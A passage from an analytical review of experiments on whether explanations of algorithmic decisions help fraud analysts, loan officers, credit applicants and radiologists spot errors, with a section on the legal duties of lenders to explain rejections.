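| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

The analysts did little better than chance when they saw only the score. They regained between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy when they were given explanations.

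Jesus and colleagues reported that this gain was not statistically significant for any of the three methods, though Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. The drop in accuracy when the score appeared was significant (p = 0.08) under a lenient threshold of 0.10.

Part of that drop came from the mix of orders. The percentages in the table imply that fraud made up about 46% of the orders in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. The analysts approved most orders in every stage, so a higher share of fraud lowered their accuracy. If each stage had contained equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate orders, accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to 53%, and explanations would have added 4 to 7 points instead of 6 to 9.

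The three methods also explained the same scores with quite different features. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5% of their six features in common. LIME's lists were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 89.7% of them. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster.

### What a wrong decision costs

Because accuracy ignores what each error costs, Amarasinghe and colleagues used percent dollar regret (PDR), which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would have earned from perfect ones:

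$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,B + \alpha\,A}{(1+\lambda)\,L}$$

Here $L$ is the total dollar value of all the legitimate orders, $B$ is the value of the legitimate orders that the analyst blocked, and $A$ is the value of the fraudulent orders that the analyst approved. The other terms set the costs, which the researchers estimated from past orders and conversations with the analysts:

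- $\lambda = 3$ is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the present order. Customers came back 2.3 times in a year on average, and the researchers wanted to cover several years.
- $\beta = 0.5$ is the chance that blocking a legitimate order loses the sale. The customer may instead pay with another card, and the data did not show how often that happens.
- $\delta = 0.1$ is the chance that the customer never returns.
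- $\alpha = 3$ is the cost of approving a fraudulent order, as a multiple of its value. The retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and pays a surcharge, and may attract more fraud or penalties from card processors. (The paper prints this value as −3, but the formula needs a positive cost.)

Blocking a legitimate order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, while approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value.

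Suppose two analysts review the same ten $100 orders, two of which are fraudulent. If each legitimate order is worth four times its price, counting future business, an analyst who approved only the eight legitimate orders would earn 8 × 4 × $100 = $3,200.

| | Fraudulent orders approved | Legitimate orders blocked | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 0 | 3 | 70% | $240 | 7.5% |
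| Lenient analyst | 1 | 0 | 90% | $300 | 9.4% |

The lenient analyst is 20 percentage points more accurate but costs the retailer $60 more. If the fraudulent order that got through had been for a $500 laptop, the loss would have been $1,500 and the regret 46.9%, but accuracy would still have been 90%.

### The experiment with realistic orders

In the 2024 experiment, the analysts reviewed orders they had not seen before, about 15% of them fraudulent, as in their normal work. They could escalate a suspicious order to a senior analyst, who the researchers assumed would always be right but would need ten minutes. Each arm had 500 orders. Two arms used placebo explanations, with random or irrelevant features.

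| 2024 experiment | PDR | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
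| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Approving every order would be right about 85% of the time, more often than any row in the table. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that policy would have a regret of about 13%, which is worse than any row.

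The score saved 28 seconds per order (p = 0.0001) and raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). Regret hardly changed, because the errors the analysts avoided were mostly the less costly kind, blocking legitimate orders. The score saved time mainly by making the analysts more willing to decide for themselves. They escalated far fewer orders (p = 0.003), and since the times include ten minutes for each escalation, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

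Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations. TreeSHAP slowed analysts by 16 seconds per order (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). LIME slowed them by six seconds, which was not significant. With TreeSHAP, a team would need more than four extra hours to review 1,000 orders.

The placebos led to about the same regret as the real explanations. The analysts could tell that something was wrong with the placebos, and rated the information on the screen as worse than when they had only the order data, even though the screen still showed all of that data. But they didn't escalate more orders or make significantly worse decisions. The real lists had no measurable benefit here, unlike the explanations in He, Ying and colleagues' insulin experiment, where shuffling the features weakened the benefit.

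Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts gradually learned to ignore unhelpful lists, because they were faster with random features, which they saw near the end, than with TreeSHAP, which they saw first (p = 0.08). But the whole difference comes from the ten-minute penalties for escalations. Without those penalties, the analysts spent about 48 seconds per order with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features, compared with 38 with the score alone. They seem to have kept reading the lists, or at least the lists still slowed them down.

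Real explanations also made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. LIME, which the same people had liked least for speed in 2021, also produced the highest regret.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to experimental design, especially the fraud rate and the measure of success. Both changes were improvements, but rescoring the 2021 decisions doesn't remove the disagreement. If the analysts had caught and blocked the same percentages of orders at a fraud rate of 15%, and all orders had been worth the same, regret would have been about 11.6% with data only, 13.8% with the score and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations. The score would still seem to make decisions worse, and explanations would still seem to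 undo most of that harm.

So the analysts must have decided differently in 2024. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have been confused because half the orders were fraudulent, far more than they expected. The analysts also had more experience with this kind of test by then, and could escalate the hardest orders.

Chance is at least as good an explanation. The 2021 figure for analysts' accuracy with the score alone came from about 200 orders, so it had a margin of error of around six points either way. Both main 2021 findings depend on that figure. If the analysts happened to do badly in that stage, the score would look harmful and the explanations that followed would look helpful, even if neither had any effect.

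### What three analysts can show

Three analysts can review enough orders to reveal a large change in their own speed. The researchers assigned orders to the study arms at random, and the slowdown remained after they adjusted for differences between the analysts. These three were all the analysts available for this retailer. The evidence on speed is therefore fairly direct for a manager deciding whether to add the lists to these analysts' screens.

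It is much weaker evidence about other analysts. In interviews afterwards, one of the three said the explanations could point to data worth a closer look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and the third read and double-checked them. A team of analysts like the third would lose more time than this one did and might catch more errors.

All the analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the lists can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. In all five arms with a list, the analysts caught less fraud than with the score alone. This drop also occurred in the placebo arms, so any list may have caused it, or the analysts may have become more lenient over time. Each arm had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so chance could also have contributed.

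The result on money is weaker than the result on speed. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% confidence intervals for regret of 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone. These imply that TreeSHAP could have cut regret by up to about 2.4 points or raised it by up to about 3.4. A cut of 2.4 points would be about a quarter of the money lost, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit the retailer would care about.

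In the same paper, the orders in the LIME arm seem to have been harder, which may explain that arm's high regret. The fraud model acting alone had a regret of 16.4% on those orders, compared with 10.2% and 10.9% on the orders in the other two explanation arms.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether the lists contained useful information that the analysts had overlooked. They trained machine-learning models to detect fraud from what the analysts had seen, with or without an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve the performance of these simulated users either, which suggests that training the analysts better might not have helped much. But each simulated user learned from only 1,000 orders, and its results were about as uncertain as the analysts'.

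Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the later fraud experiment, conclude in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) that "Existing XAI methods are not useful for decision-making." They also cite a test in which people matched documents, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Standard explanations made participants more confident but worsened their decisions. The two experiments justify doubt about adding general-purpose feature lists to a screen, but three analysts and a simplified matching task are far too little evidence for a claim about all decision-making.

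### SHAP and false alarms

A larger but less realistic experiment had already found no benefit from SHAP. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 participants to decide whether a model's alerts were true or false alarms. The participants were mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and the alerts were not about fraud.

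In the first part, 102 undergraduates looked at people a model had classed as high earners and judged whether the model was right. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. An equivalence test ruled out an effect of more than five percentage points in either direction.

That is stronger evidence than an ordinary null result, and stronger than any evidence from the fraud experiments on the quality of decisions. However, the students answered each question before they saw the explanation. People often stick to a first answer, so the effect might have been larger if the students had seen everything at once.

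The second part avoided this problem by showing all the information together. Fifty-seven people judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics, and SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy. This result was much less precise, though, and compatible with SHAP halving or more than doubling the odds of a correct answer. SHAP also did not help significantly more when its values agreed with human intuition.

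The explanations did lead participants to notice facts they would otherwise have ignored. When judging one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a large SHAP value for absences. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the fourteen cases, but noticing these facts did not make participants measurably better at spotting false alarms.

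### Better results from lending

Recent field experiments with loan evaluators are more encouraging. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Disagreeing with the algorithm helped most when its reasons seemed to contradict each other.

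In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective and more effective, but not much more frequent, which is how appropriate reliance should look. Evaluators working with the algorithm also wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu adds that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

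*1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) reports a similar experiment at a large Asian microloan company. People improved on the algorithm's decisions only when they had both extensive information about the borrower and an explanation. Those with both reduced defaults, apparently because a factor listed in the explanation reminded them of other details that the algorithm had handled badly. The two experiments are so similar that they may not be independent evidence.

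Extensive information can't be enough on its own, because the fraud analysts had more than 100 details about every order. One difference may be that the loan algorithm was highly accurate, so its occasional mistakes may have stood out, while the fraud analysts saw only orders that were hard for the model. Loan evaluators may also know things that the algorithm does not. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit to an AI's recommendations when decisions drew more on soft information, which is hard to put into numbers. That study did not test explanations, so the link is only plausible.

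The evidence on auditors is older and concerns reliance more than correctness. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found that when the explanation for a piece of evidence was less specific, auditors thought about the evidence less deeply and made judgements that suggested an aversion to algorithms. A more detailed explanation might therefore reduce underreliance, but it could just as easily increase overreliance when the system is wrong. Comparable experiments with anti-money-laundering investigators seem to be scarce.

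All these experiments showed people the explanation whether or not they would have chosen to see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations made their decisions more accurate.

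## Can borrowers use an explanation to spot a wrong credit decision?

Professionals such as loan officers and fraud analysts decide many cases about other people, and may learn how often the algorithm is wrong. A rejected borrower sees one decision, about themselves, and has to choose whether to accept or challenge it. Most borrowers know little about credit scoring, but they know their own income and debts better than the lender does.

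A borrower who accepts a wrong rejection may go without credit, while one who challenges a correct rejection mostly wastes some time. A loan officer can overrule an algorithm on a hunch, but a borrower has to give the lender a reason to change the decision, so an explanation is most useful to the borrower if it shows what went wrong.

The credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in February 2025, tested whether explanations help people spot wrong decisions.

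### Five credit card applications

The 8,860 participants were all UK adults and answered online. Each judged the same five credit card applications, in random order, while imagining being the applicant. For each one, they saw six facts that they had to treat as true: recent debt collection accounts, recent late payments, the share of their credit they had paid off, the share of their credit limit in use, their income and their total credit limit. They then read a message from the lender with the outcome and an explanation, and chose to accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know". They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for every correct answer.

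The algorithm was a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that sorts applicants into groups. The researchers built it from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of the five decisions were right, one an acceptance and one a rejection. The other three were wrong rejections:

- **Wrong data entry:** the profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message listed one.
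- **Overreliance on one factor:** the applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their credit limit, but the algorithm rejected them over a single debt collection account.
- **Ignored factor:** the applicant earned £280,000, but the algorithm took no account of income. It rejected them because of a late payment and heavy use of their existing credit.

Each participant saw one of four types of explanation throughout. The comparison group saw a description of the data, which listed all six facts with their sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw a feature-based explanation, which listed only the facts the algorithm had used, with how important each was and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval. A third group saw that list with sources and averages added. The last group saw what the third group saw plus the exact rule, for example that the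 lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

The table shows how many people in the comparison group judged each decision correctly, and the difference in percentage points for the other groups:

| | Data description | Feature-based | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
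| Overreliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **All five** | **82%** | **−3** | **−4** | **−7** |

Over 90% of participants in every group accepted the correct rejection, so they weren't simply challenging every one. The feature-based explanation slightly helped people challenge the rejection caused by a wrong data entry, but made them less likely to challenge the two caused by faults in the algorithm. With about 2,200 people in each group, the margin of error for those two drops is roughly three percentage points either way, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

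The feature-based explanation would therefore lead to more correct challenges overall only if bad data caused most wrong rejections. If the remaining wrong rejections were split evenly between the other two faults, bad data would have to cause more than about 78% of the total. The experiment did not estimate how often real lenders make each kind of error.

### Understanding more and challenging less

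Participants also answered questions about how the algorithm worked and how they felt about the explanation:

| | Data description | Feature-based | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Understood the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

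The data description did not mention importance, so its readers had to guess, which makes the 18-point gain in the first row less surprising. But the question was a practical one. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), which prints the full questionnaire, shows that participants had to pick the change to their profile most likely to get a rejected application accepted. Feature-based explanations thus helped people see what to change next time but made it harder for them to find grounds to contest the decision, so two aims that Wachter and colleagues had listed separately conflicted here.

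The second row shows whether people understood that the algorithm only flagged risky applications for staff to review. Every message included this, but adding the rule made people less likely to remember it. The rule ended with "then Reject the application", which may have made people think the algorithm made the decision itself.

Belton and colleagues highlight that confidence rose while accuracy fell. The contrast is real, but they asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision *if they thought it was wrong*, which measures willingness to object more than ability to spot an error. Someone could feel readier to object and still see fewer reasons to do so. The answers about having enough information are a clearer warning. People were most satisfied with the explanation that left them worst at judging decisions, so a lender that chose its letters by customer survey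 would probably have picked that explanation.

### Finding the right grounds

Every message stated that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave "a valid, appropriate reason". Participants who challenged a decision therefore also chose a reason from a list, and the annex reports how many chose the right one. Multiplying that share by the share who challenged gives the proportion of all participants who challenged for the right reason:

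| | Data description | Feature-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong data entry** | | |
| Challenged | 92% | 95% |
| Of those, gave the right reason | 69% | 80% |
| Challenged for the right reason | 64% | 76% |
| **Ignored factor** | | |
| Challenged | 51% | 40% |
| Of those, gave the right reason | 61% | 41% |
| Challenged for the right reason | 31% | 16% |

On this measure, the feature-based explanation helped far more with the wrong data entry than the two-point gain suggests. Many people in the comparison group had challenged that rejection without naming the mistake, perhaps because an applicant with a clean record and an average income seemed to deserve a credit card. In real life, a lender can act much more easily on a specific complaint, such as "I have never had a debt collection account", than on a complaint that the decision seems unfair.

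The harm was also greater for the ignored factor, income, where the share who challenged the decision for the right reason fell by half. The feature-based explanation listed the facts the algorithm had considered, so its readers had better evidence of the fault than anyone in the comparison group, but they had to notice that income was missing from the table.

(The same calculation means little for overreliance on one factor. Most people who challenged that rejection said that the algorithm had ignored something important, which was also true.)

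### Checking the rule instead of the decision

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that errors become harder to notice as the amount of information grows, as an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested. For the wrong data entry, the data description had six rows, while the feature-based table had only one, which contained the mistake. If the shorter table caused the two-point gain, the gain could disappear or reverse with a real credit model that uses dozens of features.

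However, the amount of information can't explain the harm. When the algorithm relied too much on one factor, fewer people challenged the decision, even though the feature-based table was again only one row long. The researchers suggest that in such cases, explaining the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed that logic instead of asking whether the logic makes sense.

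The best evidence for this comes from comparing the last two groups, which saw the same tables and differed only in whether they also saw the rule (and the sentence that introduced it). Adding the rule lowered correct challenges by 12 points for overreliance, five for the ignored factor and two for the wrong data entry. Someone who reads that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts, and then finds a 1 in the table, can confirm that the lender applied its rule even if the 1 is a mistake. That may be why the rule also cancelled out the small benefit for data errors.

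Some participants may have given up. A fixed rule can make a challenge look hopeless even when the rule is unreasonable, especially after a warning that only valid reasons count. The list of reasons for accepting a decision did not include this one. Resignation probably explains only part of the effect, because participants were playing a role and earned money for correct answers, so they had less reason to be discouraged than a real applicant would.

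### What the design leaves uncertain

The comparison group had two advantages. Only this group saw the applicant's income (£280,000) beside the average for past applicants (£43,166). It was also the only group told that the algorithm did not always consider all the information shown, which is close to a hint about the ignored factor. Even the combined version lacked both, because it listed only the features the algorithm had used.

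The drops of 6 and 11 points may therefore come partly from information the feature-based explanation left out. A table with all six facts and "not used" beside income might have done much better, but no participant saw one. The comparison with and without the rule does not have this problem, so its result is more reliable.

No group received a decision without an explanation. Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision they knew nothing about, but those people would still have had the profile, and many would surely have wondered why someone earning £180,000 couldn't get a credit card. Without such a group, the experiment can't show whether a feature-based explanation is worse than a bare rejection or only worse than a good description of the data. When the data is wrong, a feature-based explanation is very likely better than a bare rejection,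 since an applicant can't point to a mistaken entry without seeing it.

The definition of a correct decision is also debatable. The researchers called a decision correct if it matched their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicants were invented, so there was no real outcome to check. The applicant who earned £280,000 had paid off only 2% of their credit, was using 80% of their limit and had recently paid late. A cautious lender might reject them even after considering income, and real lenders also weigh things other than the risk of a missed payment. Some of the 49% who did not challenge this rejection may have had good reason. All four groups judged the same applicant, so this doesn't explain the differences between them, but it makes it less certain that fewer challenges meant worse judgement.

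The study used only one case for each kind of error, so the results may depend on details of those cases. The decision tree was also much simpler than many credit models, and used at most four facts about any of these applicants. With a more complex model, the lender could not state an exact rule in a sentence or two, and the feature-based explanation would be an approximation from a method such as SHAP. Real borrowers would have a stronger motive to find mistakes and would recognise their own records, but they might also challenge correct rejections.

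### What lenders have to explain

American law has the most specific requirement. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or explains how to get them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their credit.

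This duty still applies to lenders that use machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has archived its guidance on the sample forms for these notices (CFPB, 2023), but that does not change the regulation. Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the agency issued a circular on 5 May 2026 requiring lenders to give specific and accurate reasons even if their model is proprietary or impossible to interpret.

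The agency also amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but neither the changes nor a lawsuit over them seems to affect the duty to give reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three main changes, none of which concerns that duty. One ends liability for lending policies that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent. Two organisations sued over these changes on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

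In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result, the firm said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her implied that her credit was very good.

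The court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied, in a form they can understand and use to contest the decision. The explanation must make clear which of the person's data the firm used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court added that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

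This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. When a lender's staff make the final decision, as in the FCA experiment, the right may not apply, depending on how heavily they rely on the algorithm.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect. It entitles people significantly affected by a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. Under the Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. But a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for such systems from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

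It is less clear whether the postponement includes Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The article may therefore already be in force, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so borrowers probably can't make much use of the right before 2 December 2027.

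The United Kingdom, by contrast, replaced its version of the GDPR rule on automated decisions with a more permissive one in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

### Would the required explanations help?

An American adverse-action notice resembles the feature-based explanation in the FCA experiment, except that it lists only the factors that counted against the applicant. It should help applicants spot wrong data fairly well. An applicant who has never had a debt collection account but sees one listed as the reason for rejection knows what to dispute. Disputing it can still be complicated, because a rejected borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories.

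The notice is much less useful for exposing a bad model. The applicant with an income of £180,000 would also learn that the reason was a debt collection account, and that explanation would be specific, accurate and legally sufficient. Regulation B requires the stated reasons to match the factors the model used, but a notice can meet that standard even if those factors are a poor basis for the decision.

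The European rules come closer to giving borrowers what they need. The right of access to personal data, which the court treated as separate from the right to an explanation, lets people check whether the lender's records are correct. The explanation must show which data the lender used, so a careful reader could work out that income was not included. But in the FCA experiment, people who had that information were less likely to notice the omission.

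A counterfactual explanation might not help with this error either. The court referred to changes in the data that the firm had taken into account, and an ignored factor is not part of that data. An applicant with an income of £280,000 might learn that they would have been approved if they had used less of their credit limit. The rule in the experiment gave much the same information, since it applied only to people using more than 78% of their limit. This applicant could have avoided the rule by repaying about £40, though another branch of the decision tree might still have rejected them. Knowing this could help them get a credit card, but it doesn't show that the algorithm ignored their income. A sentence such as "your income did not affect this decision" would show that directly, but none of the four explanations included one.

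The FCA's Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, requires firms to test, where appropriate, whether their communications support good outcomes. The FCA does not prescribe any particular form of explanation. A lender could test its rejection letters by planting errors in sample decisions and counting how many customers find them with each version of the letter.

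## Do written explanations from language models do better?

None of the explanations that applicants saw in the FCA experiment stated plainly that the algorithm had ignored their income. A language model can write a sentence like that about any decision, but it can also write an equally fluent justification for a wrong decision. Experiments on written explanations have produced some of the best results in this field and several clear failures.

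### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The strongest medical result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. (Philipp Spitzer also led the bird identification experiment.) In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed in their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw output from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

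- a single diagnosis, with no reasoning or a brief remark that mostly repeated the case description
- five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| | AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
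| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). If the reasoning itself caused that gain, its effect was far larger than that of any heatmap in the earlier experiments with clinicians.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. It got 16 of the 20 cases right that way, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra correct case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

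The researchers checked for this with a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, and step-by-step reasoning still did better. They also compared the formats on only the cases where all three were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list of five, and step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

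That second check is fairer but weak. Judging from the percentages, only eight cases qualified, and scores around 90% left little room for improvement. The check also excluded the cases in which the format changed GPT-4's answer. The results are therefore compatible with a benefit from reading the reasoning but don't establish one.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the AI was wrong. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with such reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of wrong single diagnoses. They followed right diagnoses 94% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91% when it was sound. If they had been checking the steps, errors should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

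Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its first choice 63% to 80% of the time when that choice was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

The experiment also used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which is far behind current models, though even that version did better on its own than any group of radiologists. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, whether or not the user sees it, so doctors may now get the more accurate diagnosis without reading the steps. A better model would be wrong less often, but the experiment can't show whether doctors would catch its remaining mistakes.

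### Written reasons beside a chest X-ray

An earlier experiment, reported in *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), had found a clear problem with written explanations. In it, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. Most had training in reading X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map as well, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

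The written explanations came from a smaller model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they sounded like a radiologist's and expressed a similar degree of certainty.

Across all the images, people were about equally accurate with all four versions. But when the AI was wrong, people given only written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people given saliency maps and 7.3 points less accurate than people given both. Written explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions overall, with 67.3% accepted, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

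Participants still preferred the text, on average ranking it first and saliency maps last. They also believed the AI was 17% less accurate when it showed maps than when it showed text, although the underlying model was the same.

The effect of combining text and maps depended on the quality of the explanation. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, regardless of whether the AI's suggestion was right. An explanation could therefore point the reader in the right direction or the wrong one:

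| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly correct explanation** | Supports a good suggestion | Makes a bad suggestion convincing |
| **Mostly incorrect explanation** | Casts doubt on a good suggestion | Exposes a bad suggestion |

In the two helpful situations (top left and bottom right), text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation, and by 7.1 points compared with text alone. In the two misleading situations, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, but this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

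One possible reason is that readers can compare the text with the map. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, readers can tell that something is wrong more easily than they could from either one alone. The experiment didn't test this mechanism, however.

The combination might do better in practice than it did on average in this study. The researchers deliberately chose a wide range of good and bad explanations, whereas wrong suggestions usually come with worse ones. The situations in which the combination helped could therefore be more common in a hospital. But that depends on the model, since a more fluent one might describe an X-ray mostly accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

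The 2026 radiologist study did not find the same increase in following wrong advice when the AI gave a single diagnosis with reasoning. It tested specialists and used a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither experiment shows that text alone helps doctors catch errors.

### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

The best evidence that written explanations can help people catch errors comes from logic questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, includes two experiments in which the AI was right on six of ten questions. The main measure was recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

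In the first experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Students who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. This is limited evidence against written explanations, because the differences between the AI formats were not quite significant (p = 0.055) and accuracy was similar in all four AI groups, at 53.5% to 60.5%.

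The two groups also used different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, supplied the answers and explanations for one group, while a specialised network supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. The researchers matched the two systems' error rates, but one system's errors may have been easier to spot than the other's.

In the second experiment, 80 students had to analyse short arguments in questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations, and human experts had written the other set.

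| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more right advice and corrected more wrong advice, as appropriate reliance requires. They also did better than ChatGPT-5 alone, which scored 60%, and few experiments of any kind have found both results.

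The 24-point gain in accuracy over the answer alone is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 students per group. The improvement in recovery is less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake. The students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

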